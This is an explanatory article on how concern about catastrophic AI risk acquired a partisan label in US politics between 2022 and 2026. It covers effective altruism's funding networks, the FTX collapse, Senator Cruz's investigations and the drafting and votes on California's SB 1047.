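# The partisan coding of AI safety in United States politics

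## What partisan coding means and how it could affect AI policy

The partisan coding of AI safety is the process by which Americans came to associate concern about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence with particular political groups. In 2022, few politicians of either party had a position on the subject. Over the next four years, supporters and opponents linked AI safety with effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and an early funder of work on AI risk), California Democrats, the Biden administration, the AI company Anthropic, and, after the November 2026 elections, an incoming Democratic majority in Congress. The association was never complete, since some of the strongest supporters of safety rules are conservatives, including Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri.

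AI safety policy means rules that aim to prevent large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems. A typical rule would require a developer to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents, or test whether a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and statutes usually define it by the computing power or money used to train it. Rules on bias, privacy, child protection and data centers are separate policies. The same politicians often argue about all of them at once, so it is easy to mistake a vote on one for a position on another.

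### Coding, polarization and ordinary disagreement

A position has a partisan code when people read it as belonging to one party or faction, whatever its content. A rough test for coding is whether a senator would vote for a bill under one sponsor and against the same text under another. A senator who would oppose the bill under any sponsor, because she thinks testing rules would slow American firms while Chinese firms carried on, has an ordinary disagreement about regulation, like those the parties have long had over banks and power plants.

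Nobody can run this test in practice. Observers see votes and speeches but have to infer motives, so the useful evidence is indirect. Politicians sometimes reverse their position on a bill after its sponsor changes but its text doesn't. Opponents sometimes attack a bill's backers without addressing its provisions. Two bills with similar content but different backers sometimes have different outcomes.

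Polarization is the measured gap between the parties on an issue, among voters or officials. It can exist without coding, since Democrats and Republicans may differ over an AI rule only because they differ over regulation in general. Coding can also exist without polarization, at least for a while, as when a lobbyist persuades a committee chairman that a bill is an effective-altruist project. Most voters have never heard of effective altruism, and those in both parties may still agree about what the bill would do.

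General hostility to AI is different from concern about AI safety. A voter can oppose a data center in his county without having a view on frontier models, and many of the people most worried about catastrophe build AI for a living. Dislike of AI is also only weakly related to party. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) found equal concern in the two parties but different views on regulation.

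### How an issue acquires a party label

A new issue usually has no partisan association at first. Few voters have heard of it, and no party platform mentions it. Then a group that people already recognize takes it up, such as a movement, a company, a wing of a party, or the politicians of one state. People who know nothing about the issue then apply their opinion of the group to it.

When a president signs an order and a rival candidate promises to revoke it, supporters of each learn which position is theirs. Political scientists call this kind of signal from party leaders a party cue. Vice President JD Vance gave one at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, when he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

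Voters then follow their party's cue, which is a sensible shortcut for most of them. Hardly anyone will read a bill about training compute, and it takes less effort to rely on a party they trust on other issues. Voters may also become suspicious of a policy when they learn that the other party supports it.

The last step happens among officials. Once a party's activists and donors treat a position as belonging to the opposing party, a legislator who holds it risks a primary challenge or the president's anger, and must decide whether AI is worth that risk. Some who privately agree with the position will keep quiet. Their silence hides that anyone in the party ever disagreed, so the next partisan cue meets less resistance.

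Race is the standard American example. In 1964 both parties had supporters and opponents of civil rights, and a larger share of Republicans than of Democrats in Congress voted for the Civil Rights Act. But a Democratic president signed it, and that year's Republican presidential nominee, Barry Goldwater, had voted against it. Edward Carmines and James Stimson argued in *Issue Evolution* (1989) that party leaders took distinct positions on race after 1964 and that voters followed them. The political scientist Kyle Saunders thinks this account is right about the trigger but only half right about the mechanism. In *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, he restates an argument he first made with Alan Abramowitz in 1998, that as the parties' leaders grew more distinct, voters who already held consistently liberal or conservative views could see which party suited them and moved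 to it.

The dispute matters for AI because the two accounts lead to different predictions. If party leaders mostly shape voters' views, AI safety will become associated with whichever party's leaders adopt it, and a few prominent Republicans could still change that association. If voters mostly sort themselves, their existing views on regulation and technology will decide which party supports AI safety, and who promotes it will matter less. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) offers some early support for the second view. It summarizes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians, which found that beliefs about AI's economic effects already tracked political preferences. The researchers also concluded that politicians could exploit those differences, which would still give leaders considerable influence.

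The closest study of partisan coding in AI policy is *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff followed four efforts to regulate AI that became law in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022, and surveyed 129 state legislators. They identify four "partisan triggers": how advocates define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who speaks for and against the bill, and which existing policy area the bill falls under.

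A bill in Idaho is an example of the first trigger. In 2019 Greg Chaney, a Republican legislator, sponsored a bill on the algorithms that courts use to assess defendants before trial. Supporters at first warned of racial bias, and opponents in committee replied that the bias was speculative or did not exist. Chaney and his allies, who included the bail industry's trade group, then argued instead that nobody could see how the software weighed its factors and that the public should be able to. The amended bill no longer required the tools to be free of bias but still required them to be open to the public. The legislature, which had a large Republican majority, passed it unanimously.

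In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties voted to require employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews and to obtain their consent. Two years later, a small bloc of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some of those employers to report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed and hired. In Colorado, ten insurance associations and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups took opposing sides on a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. The next year, six academics testified on a bill restricting facial recognition, all in favor. Although that bill was in some ways tougher, some Republicans voted for it, including legislators who had spoken against the insurance bill.

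The evidence covers only four laws, all of which dealt with bias, transparency or policing rather than catastrophic risk, and the survey had a response rate of about 2%. Still, the cases make it plausible that sponsors, witnesses and wording can change votes on AI within a single legislature and a single year. They also suggest that any later split could have a cause other than party cues. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus" in which both parties could accept a notice requirement, Republicans because it headed off stronger rules and Democrats because it might lead to them. If so, the parties would have divided as soon as anyone proposed a real mandate, even without party cues.

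### The starting point in 2023 and 2024

Congress began with similar agreement. Members of both parties founded AI caucuses in the House in 2017 and the Senate in 2019. In February 2024 the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and appointed twelve members each (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, 2024). Two Californians led it, the Republican Jay Obernolte as chairman and the Democrat Ted Lieu as co-chairman. Its members included Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York and Michael Cloud of Texas, who disagree on most other issues.

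On December 17, 2024, the task force published a single report with more than 80 recommendations, and both party leaders welcomed it. Johnson spoke of a bipartisan vision and Jeffries of guardrails against bad actors, but neither described AI policy as something his party had to defend against the other.

The members agreed on less than the membership list suggests. According to Axios' *What's next for the House AI report* (2024), they endorsed no specific bills because disagreements over language had made trying to do so counterproductive. They agreed that someone should mitigate harms such as bias, but disagreed about how. They emphasized enforcing existing law through existing regulators, and Obernolte said Congress had "some runway" to work through the rest. There was also little reason to finish legislation in December, a few weeks before Republicans took control of the Senate and the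 White House.

In 2024, AI safety had no party label, and the parties agreed on broad aims but not on binding rules for frontier models. Later fights over such rules are therefore poor evidence that an earlier agreement broke down.

### The factions

Commentators who map the argument over AI rarely find only two sides. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies, and Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts six groups. Five matter most for the history of AI safety policy. (Gage's sixth, the pragmatists, work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.)

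AI safety advocates believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic and want binding rules on frontier developers now. Many of them came from effective altruism. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* recounts that by 2019 that movement's leading thinkers had come to regard rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the next century. The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Gage reports that AI safety advocates want the issue to belong to both parties, so their own strategists are trying to avoid a party label.

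Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible with little regulation. The technology right combines that view with Republican politics. Its best-known figures include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, whom President Trump made his AI czar. They argue that regulation protects incumbents and helps China, and that one federal law should replace state laws.

Conservative populists such as Hawley and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon distrust large technology companies and often favor limits on AI. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* lists their worries about lost jobs, vast power in the hands of a small elite, and the effects on families and children. Their proposals are sometimes vague and tend toward limits on minors' use of chatbots or on data center construction.

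Progressive populists, who come from the labor movement and the Democratic left, are also suspicious of AI companies. They worry more about who controls AI than about the technology itself. Senator Bernie Sanders has been raising the issue of displaced workers the longest.

Critics focused on present harms, many of them academics such as the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru, study bias, surveillance and deception by systems already in use. Schneier's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* contrasts people alarmed by what chatbots and deepfakes are doing now with people who fear far-future risks that sound like science fiction. Some critics of present harms regard talk of catastrophe as a distraction, so a Democrat who takes their advice may support much AI regulation but little AI safety policy.

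Saunders argues that the divide over AI cuts across party lines, with supporters and opponents of the technology among both Democrats and Republicans. He cautions that his map describes politicians, donors and policy experts, not voters at large. He also notes that left-wing and right-wing populists agree much more on whom to blame than on what to do. A coalition for safety rules could draw on four of the five factions, but only one of them organized around catastrophic risk.

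### The rules that decide whether a policy passes and lasts

A party label hurts a policy more in institutions where the policy needs more votes from the other party.

Most Senate bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, so a minority can block them with a filibuster. Budget bills can avoid this through reconciliation, a procedure that limits what they can contain. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, as NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported, and their Senate caucus will hold 56 seats from January 3, 2027. They will still need at least four Republican votes to pass an ordinary bill that Republicans filibuster. A majority could change the rule, but Democrats can lose no more than five votes from their caucus, and Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) counts four members who have publicly opposed abolishing the filibuster.

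A bill that passes the Senate and the House needs the president's signature. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Trump keeps the veto until January 2029, and Democrats will be 11 votes short of an override in the Senate alone.

Presidents can act without Congress by issuing executive orders. An order directs federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only where an existing statute gives the president that power. A new president can revoke a predecessor's orders on the first day in office.

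A party that controls a state's legislature and governor's office may be able to pass state laws without help from its opponents. These laws are vulnerable to preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Congress can preempt state laws by statute, but a president cannot do so by executive order alone.

The Senate's 60-vote threshold makes a federal AI safety law hard to pass, but it would also make that law hard to repeal and state laws hard to preempt. A party label would therefore probably do the most harm to federal bills, which need votes from both parties, and to executive orders, which a later president from the other party can easily cancel. In a state controlled by one party, the label might barely hurt a bill's chances and might even help them.

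Partisan coding may have affected AI safety policy in two ways between 2022 and 2026. It may have made policy harder to pass, if proposals lost votes or signatures that the same text would have won under another name. It may also have made policy harder to keep once adopted. A defeat or repeal alone does not show that partisan coding was the cause, because most bills fail, AI companies lobby hard against rules they dislike, and a new president may revoke an order because he objects to what it does.

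## Effective altruism and AI policy after the collapse of FTX

Effective altruism began as a movement about charity. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. Some members then reasoned that future people matter as much as living ones and may far outnumber them, so preventing human extinction could do more good than any other use of the money. This view, which they call longtermism, led many of them to work on advanced AI.

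### How the money and people reached Washington

Open Philanthropy, which Dustin Moskovitz finances with his wife, Cari Tuna, was making large AI grants years before Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became a major donor. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation for Politico, reported these grants among others:

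| Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million | before its 2019 launch |
| CSET | $42 million | 2021 |
| First Horizon fellows | nearly $3 million | 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | late 2022 |
| RAND, for work on AI risk | $5.5 million | April 2023 |
| RAND, for work on biosecurity | $10 million | May 2023 |

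CSET, a think tank that advises officials on technology and security, depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy for funding. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House in March 2021. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to the government. Buchanan later helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China. Matheny left the White House in mid-2022 and became head of RAND, a large research organization that works mainly for the federal government.

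### What Bankman-Fried paid for

Bankman-Fried gave to longtermist causes mainly through the FTX Future Fund, which launched publicly in late February 2022 to improve "humanity's long-term prospects." According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the fund made 262 grants worth $132 million in its first four months, including about $32 million for AI safety research. His companies also invested about $500 million in Anthropic that spring, more than 15 times the amount of the fund's AI safety grants.

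Sam Bankman-Fried's political giving is harder to count. Stars and Stripes (2022) found about $40 million in federal records for the 2022 elections, mostly to groups aligned with Democrats. Fox Business' *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried was also prolific donor to Republicans* put his disclosed gifts to Republicans at hundreds of thousands of dollars. After the collapse, he said in an interview quoted by CBS News that he had given Republicans roughly the same amount as Democrats but had kept those gifts "dark" because he thought reporters would object. The evidence for that claim is largely his own word. There is better evidence that his colleague Ryan Salame supported Republicans, spending about $20 million according to Fortune (2022). The Institute for New Economic Thinking counted more broadly and found more than $89 million since 2019. It linked the surge in 2021 and 2022 to a campaign,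 unrelated to AI, to keep crypto free of federal regulation.

Effective altruism was plainly visible in only one race, a Democratic primary. Protect Our Future, a super PAC that Bankman-Fried largely financed, spent $24.2 million on the 2022 elections. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates.) ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures* shows that $10.5 million of this supported Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate in Oregon's new 6th District who had worked on AI governance at Oxford and at CSET. The PAC spent $11.4 million in total on that primary, according to ProPublica's *Oregon’s 6th District House Race*. By late April, no other congressional candidate in the country had attracted half as much outside spending as Flynn, according to OPB (2022), Oregon's public broadcaster.

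Flynn didn't run on AI. His campaign manager told Willamette Week (2022) that the country needed his expertise to avoid ever going through another pandemic like the last one. House Majority PAC, a group close to Speaker Nancy Pelosi, added $939,000 in support of Flynn, and OPB reported that six of his rivals condemned the PAC in a joint statement for taking sides. He conceded on election night, with Andrea Salinas leading him 41% to 19% in early returns reported by Willamette Week. The episode connected an effective altruist donor with the Democratic leadership, but the people who resented it at the time were mostly other Democrats, who objected to outside money.

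### From the bankruptcy to Senator Cruz's letters

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and about $160 million in promised grants went unpaid. Politicians hurried to give away the donations they had received. Representative Chuy García of Illinois, for example, gave $2,900 to a Chicago charity. Prosecutors alleged that Bankman-Fried had used customers' deposits to make tens of millions of dollars in illegal contributions to both parties, and Fortune (2023) cited a finding that one in three members of Congress had taken money directly from FTX's leaders. Neither party had much reason to make FTX a partisan issue, since both had many recipients.

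The first sustained criticism of the movement's role in AI policy came almost a year later. On October 13, 2023, Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had chosen three senators to lead on AI legislation: the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who was then proposing with Josh Hawley to require licenses for developers of advanced AI.

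Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program pursued no particular policy, didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. But Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also promised ideological diversity. The offices of Heinrich and Blumenthal said the senators made their own decisions. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, had sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff members of both parties. RAND said no funder could influence its conclusions.

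The critics of the network in Bordelon's reporting were mostly academics who cared about bias and privacy, along with ethics watchdogs and a former Democratic congressman. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, retold the story and described Open Philanthropy's backers as left-wing. That description had some basis, since one backer, Moskovitz, had pledged $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Donald Trump.

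Three days after the Politico article, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considered enemies, along with sustainability, tech ethics, and trust and safety. He argued that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths a form of murder. The manifesto gave accelerationists a common text. He said that people who shared his outlook could be on the left or the right. He endorsed Trump the following July.

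On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors responsible had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner, who worked at CSET, had previously been at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had served on the board of a British effective altruist charity. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman had an agreement to return. Toner and McCauley left the board. Many in Silicon Valley concluded that effective altruists had nearly destroyed a leading company out of fear of its technology. The investor Vinod Khosla, a Democratic donor, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism.

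There is little evidence that ideology motivated the board's decision to fire Altman. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the decision, and the firm attributed it to a breakdown of trust rather than to concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner similarly said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board. But the board refused to explain itself that week, which let others attribute the decision to ideology.

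Congress's first formal complaint came from both parties. On December 14, 2023, Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about its new AI Safety Institute. Two more members from each party signed the letter, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). They were worried about how NIST would choose outside researchers for grants and the quality of AI safety research. They did not name any prospective grant recipient, but Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023) cited two people who said RAND was one of them. In a footnote, the members cited a RAND study of AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not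 gone through academic peer review.

Ten weeks later, three of the six signers asked for an additional $10 million for the same institute. *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024) lists Lofgren, the Democrat Haley Stevens and the Republican Jay Obernolte among those making the request. Since they wanted the institute to grow, their earlier objection had evidently been to how NIST was choosing researchers.

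Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the complaint partisan. In July 2024 he began asking federal agencies about AI staff paid by outside organizations (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*). His letter to the National Science Foundation cited Bordelon's article as a source (Senate Commerce Committee 2024). In September he demanded that RAND explain its part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. He noted RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy, Horizon and Anthropic, but devoted more of the letter to social media (Senate Commerce Committee 2024). He accused RAND of having helped the administration censor Americans and described NIST's safety standards as "woke."

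On November 21, 2024, Senator Ted Cruz asked the Biden administration's Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit that studies AI policy, should have registered as a foreign agent. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he argued that GovAI had lobbied American officials and worked with the British government's AI Safety Institute. He blamed European governments and the "radical left" and did not mention effective altruism or FTX.

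Cruz defined AI safety as a concern with disinformation, bias and the environment. He inferred that GovAI promoted left-wing social policy because it listed unemployment and inequality among AI's risks. Yet the academic critics Bordelon cited had accused the same network of caring too little about bias. Cruz had treated two groups competing for Congress's attention as one, and people worried about engineered pandemics came to be associated politically with those worried about online speech.

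### Four criticisms and the replies

Legislators can't judge advice properly if they don't know who pays the adviser, and both left and right complained about undisclosed influence. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure of the fellows' backing. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a stake. Cruz said much the same of the executive branch, and *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) extended the charge to advocacy groups. Horizon's defenders pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also pay for congressional fellows. Buchanan told the Washington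 Examiner that he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff and that Trump had used the same hiring law. Horizon also listed its fellows on its website, where Bordelon found several of them, so "undisclosed" is too strong a word for the fellowships. It better describes Alstott's licensing proposal, which he asked recipients to keep off the public internet, along with his name. RAND said he did so because the draft was unfinished.

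Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warned from the left of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Cruz and Andreessen made the same argument from the right. Its strongest form doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Sincere believers ask for licenses, and large companies can afford the lawyers and tests that a license requires, but new companies can't. Open Philanthropy's critics added that Moskovitz, its main funder, stood to gain because he had invested in Anthropic in 2021. Levine replied that rules on frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller developers, and Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said publicly that he opposed licensing. A license for every developer would favor incumbents, but a duty that applies only above a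 high threshold of computing power would mostly fall on them, at least until smaller companies grew large enough to cross it. The charge of regulatory capture later became central to the Trump administration's case against Anthropic.

The argument that extinction risk distracts from existing harms came almost entirely from the left and from academics. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would focus on AI only briefly, and that if it focused on extinction, people already harmed by biased software would get nothing. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts could study both kinds of risk at once. Congress passed no broad law on either in 2023 or 2024, so it is hard to show that one displaced the other. Venkatasubramanian may still have been right about agendas and staff time,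 which are easier to displace than votes.

Critics on both the left and the right object to the ideology itself. In 2023 the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the term TESCREAL for effective altruism, longtermism and five related philosophies. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) describes their claim that these grew out of shared traditions and assumptions. From the left, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) calls the movement a justification for oligarchy. From the right, *Effective altruism* (Carroll, 2026) calls it the atheist religion of a global elite. A serious objection is that if trillions of future lives count, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh almost any harm to people alive now. Someone who reasons this way may excuse many harms, perhaps including fraud. Most effective altruists reject that inference,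 and MacAskill condemned Bankman-Fried within days of the collapse. The case for rules on frontier models also doesn't depend on longtermism, since a voter who cares only about the next ten years has reason to want developers to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### What the funders changed

Effective altruist organizations have since changed their finances and public identity. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's main projects, agreed in 2023 to return about $27 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate and began turning those projects into separate organizations. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, then reportedly worth $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November.

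Safety groups also began to lobby openly. The Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety registered their first lobbyists in late 2023, and each spent close to $100,000 in the last quarter of that year, according to Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (2024). Effective altruist groups later sponsored legislation in California, and safety donors formed super PACs. Because lobbyists must file public reports, registering partly answers the complaint about hidden influence, but it also makes the movement look more like an ordinary interest group.

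Effective altruism still depends on AI companies' wealth. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of funding, which she estimates at $40 billion a year, depends on two companies' stock market listings. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants people outside the movement to lead the opposition to AI. He objects to the movement's closeness to the companies and its openness to letting AI take over the future, so it now faces a version of the capture argument from people who are alarmed about AI.

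### Whether FTX gave AI safety a party label

Republicans engaged with AI safety in 2023, which suggests that FTX had not made it a Democratic cause. Rounds and Young accepted Horizon fellows, Hawley proposed licensing with Blumenthal, and Senator Mitt Romney said expert testimony had confirmed his fear of AI. Members of both parties signed the House letter. The collapse of FTX damaged effective altruism's reputation in both parties, and Democrats had taken most of the disclosed money.

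FTX mattered more as a source of material for later attacks. Bordelon introduced effective altruism to his readers as a movement that a disgraced crypto founder had made famous, and this association made an obscure philosophy easier to recognize and dislike. In September 2026, after several AI leaders called for slower development, Trump officials took up the label. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism." Three days later, *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026) brought up FTX's investment in Anthropic again for a conservative audience. Nearly four years had passed since the bankruptcy, so the scandal alone does not explain the timing.

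Cruz could probably have written his 2024 letters even if FTX had never existed. He relied on RAND's work for Biden, Open Philanthropy's grants and an older Republican grievance about censorship. Effective altruists' politics would also have helped him. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% of them placed themselves on the left.

Industry lobbying is another possible cause. In 2024 Politico described a loosely coordinated campaign against strict rules, led by IBM and Meta and joined by Nvidia, Andreessen's venture firm and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Representative Ted Lieu had once said frontier models "freaked" him out but now wanted evidence of a specific threat before he would legislate, a change that party affiliation can't explain because he is a Democrat. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups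 also promoted the 2026 attacks, though he acknowledges that well-funded groups are spreading warnings about AI too. Companies had a commercial reason to oppose the rules whether or not voters had heard of Bankman-Fried, and his history gave them a convenient way to discredit the rules' supporters.

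## California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have put binding safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. Both houses of the California Legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29. One of its three sponsoring groups was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded, so opponents could direct the usual criticisms of effective altruism at a specific bill.

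### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to "covered models." A model qualified if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at about a fifth of that many operations. Fine-tuning, or further training a finished model on new data, created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. A state agency was to update the computing thresholds every year from 2027, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

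The bill dealt with "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

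Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The developer had to be able to stop training and shut down every copy of the model it controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted version of the protocol and show the state attorney general the full version on request.

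Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, have a senior executive sign an annual statement of compliance, and report any safety incident within 72 hours, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves).

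The attorney general could ask a court to stop any violation. The largest civil penalties applied only if a violation had hurt someone, damaged or stolen property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for a later one. The bill did not let companies stop employees from warning state officials about an unreasonable risk, or punish them for it, even if the company had broken no law.

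A company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $150 million would have had all of these duties, and its largest penalty for a first violation would have been $15 million. A second company that used 5 × 10^25 operations and spent $40 million would have had none of them, however dangerous its model was. A start-up that spent $1 million fine-tuning the first company's model would also have had none, but the first company would have had to take reasonable care that modified copies like the start-up's did not pose an unreasonable risk.

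### The August amendments

Wiener's first version was stricter. *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes the bill's central requirement, a "positive safety determination." The developer had to reasonably believe that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, even after later modification. The bill then went through ten amended versions, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The changes that mattered most to the companies came after the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill on August 15.

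| Subject | Before August | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Statements to the state | Under penalty of perjury | Signed by a senior executive, no perjury clause |
| Oversight body | A new Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board inside an existing agency |
| Attorney general | Could seek penalties before any harm | Main penalties only after harm or an imminent threat |
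| Fine-tuning | Threshold set by computing power | Also had to cost more than $10 million |

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in American negligence law. It requires a developer to behave as a sensible developer would, whereas reasonable assurance might have required it to show that its model was safe. Many of the changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, though Wiener did not accept all of them. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, described the amendments as the result of productive talks with industry, academics and open-source developers.

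### How legislators voted

Opposition grew while the bill was getting weaker. No one voted against it in the three Senate committees that considered it or in the first Assembly committee. The next two Assembly committees approved it 9–1 in July and 11–3 in August. On the Senate floor, votes against it rose from one in May to nine in August.

The first floor vote, on May 21, was 32–1 with seven senators not voting, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The published tallies do not list senators' parties. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) shows that in a committee vote five days earlier, all five Democrats voted yes and both Republicans abstained, so Republicans with doubts at that stage may have expressed them by not voting. The final Senate vote, on August 29, was 30–9. The chamber had nine Republicans, which suggests a nearly party-line vote, although Wiener's office called it bipartisan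 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48–16. Matching the names in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) to the members' parties gives this split:

| Party | Yes | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 |

Among Assembly members who voted, 87% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans supported SB 1047. Partisan gaps were common in Sacramento, and the bill divided the Assembly less neatly by party than another AI bill did that same afternoon. The Assembly voted 59–8 for that bill, which dealt with deceptive election deepfakes, with Democrats in favor, Republicans opposed and no member crossing party lines. All seven Democrats who had opposed SB 1047 voted for the deepfake bill. The two Republicans who supported SB 1047, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron,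 were both leaving the Assembly that year and no longer had to worry about a primary for their seats.

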